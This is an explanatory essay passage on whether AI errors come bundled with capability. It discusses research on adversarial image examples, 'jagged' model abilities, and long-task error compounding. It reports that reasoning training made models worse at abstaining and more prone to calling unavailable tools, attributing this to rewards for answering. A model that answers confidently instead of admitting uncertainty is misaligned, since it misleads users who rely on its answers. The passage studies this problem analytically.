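Training can change the generator itself, and a result from image recognition suggests why this might reduce some of its abilities. By 2019, researchers knew that changes to an image too small for people to see could make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) disputed the common view that this was a defect better training would remove.

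They altered ordinary photographs slightly so that a classifier would put each one in the wrong category. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be classified as a cat, so they labelled it "cat". They relabelled the other pictures the same way and trained a new classifier on this apparently mislabelled collection. The new classifier got 63% right on normal photographs from a standard set with ten categories, where guessing would get 10%.

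The new classifier was never trained on a normal picture with a normal label, so it must have learned about cats from the invisible changes. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that these changes contain faint patterns that help predict what is in a photograph. Using these patterns makes a classifier more accurate on normal images, but also lets an attacker fool it. Training a classifier to ignore them made it harder to fool, but usually less accurate.

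That looks like one mechanism producing both an ability and a weakness, but later work weakened the case that the two must go together. *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (Preetum Nakkiran, 2019) describes misleading changes that taught a new classifier nothing useful, so some of the weakness serves no purpose. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yao-Yuan Yang, Cyrus Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that pictures from different categories in several standard collections differ by much more than the changes attackers make, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and hard to fool. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that the faint patterns are much less useful to systems that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image.

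People also recognise dogs and cats very accurately, yet these changes rarely fool them. The link between accuracy and being fooled by such changes seems specific to particular classifiers and training methods.

### Failures that remain, and the side effects of fixing them

Surveys from 2026 describe AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can do very hard things and fail at apparently simpler ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists failures at counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors during long tasks. The report came out in February, and models have improved a lot since then.

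*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* adds that older information disrupts memory for newer information much more in language models than in people. If a meeting moves from Monday to Tuesday and then to Thursday, a model may still say it is on Monday. The survey traces some failures to the models' design. In the usual design, each word can draw only on the words before it, which makes a model sensitive to the order of information even if its training text is unbiased. A different design could avoid a flaw with that origin, so not every general system would have it.

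Mineault and colleagues blame the training data. Text records what people conclude but rarely how they monitor their own thinking or decide to change their approach, so models don't learn these skills well. They propose training models on records of how people think, such as their eye movements and what they say when thinking aloud. If they are right, adding these skills would remove many errors.

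Fixing one flaw in an AI system can still make it worse in other ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that improving one aspect of responsible AI can worsen another, such as when gains in safety reduce accuracy. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, collects several cases. In a study by Kirichenko and colleagues that covered 20 sets of questions, training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at abstaining when they should. Yin and colleagues found that training a model on school mathematics made it more likely to call software tools that weren't available. One remedy reduced this problem but made the model less useful.

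Ravikumar's explanation is that this kind of training rewards correct final answers but never rewards declining to answer. A model that learns to always give a number in mathematics may carry that habit over to questions where it should say "I don't know". If so, the harm comes from the reward rather than from better reasoning. Several groups have begun to train models with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

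Correcting a model's errors also seems to remove less of its ability when the model is more capable. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Suleymanov and colleagues in which models had to revise passages of their own answers that revealed sensitive information. Smaller models deleted between 50% and 73% of the text. GPT-5 rewrote the passages instead, and its answers stayed useful and became slightly longer.

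On long tasks, removing errors can even *add* ability. If a task has 100 steps and a system gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, it will finish the whole task correctly only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. According to Mineault and colleagues, GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a person 4 minutes about half the time, while Anthropic's Mythos can do the same with tasks that take 16 hours. They attribute this 240-fold increase essentially to lower error rates at each step, partly because the models use tools that catch mistakes. Larger models and better training improved many other things over the same period, so this isn't a controlled test of removing one flaw. But if errors were generally the price of ability, we would not expect the systems that make fewer of them to handle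 so much more.
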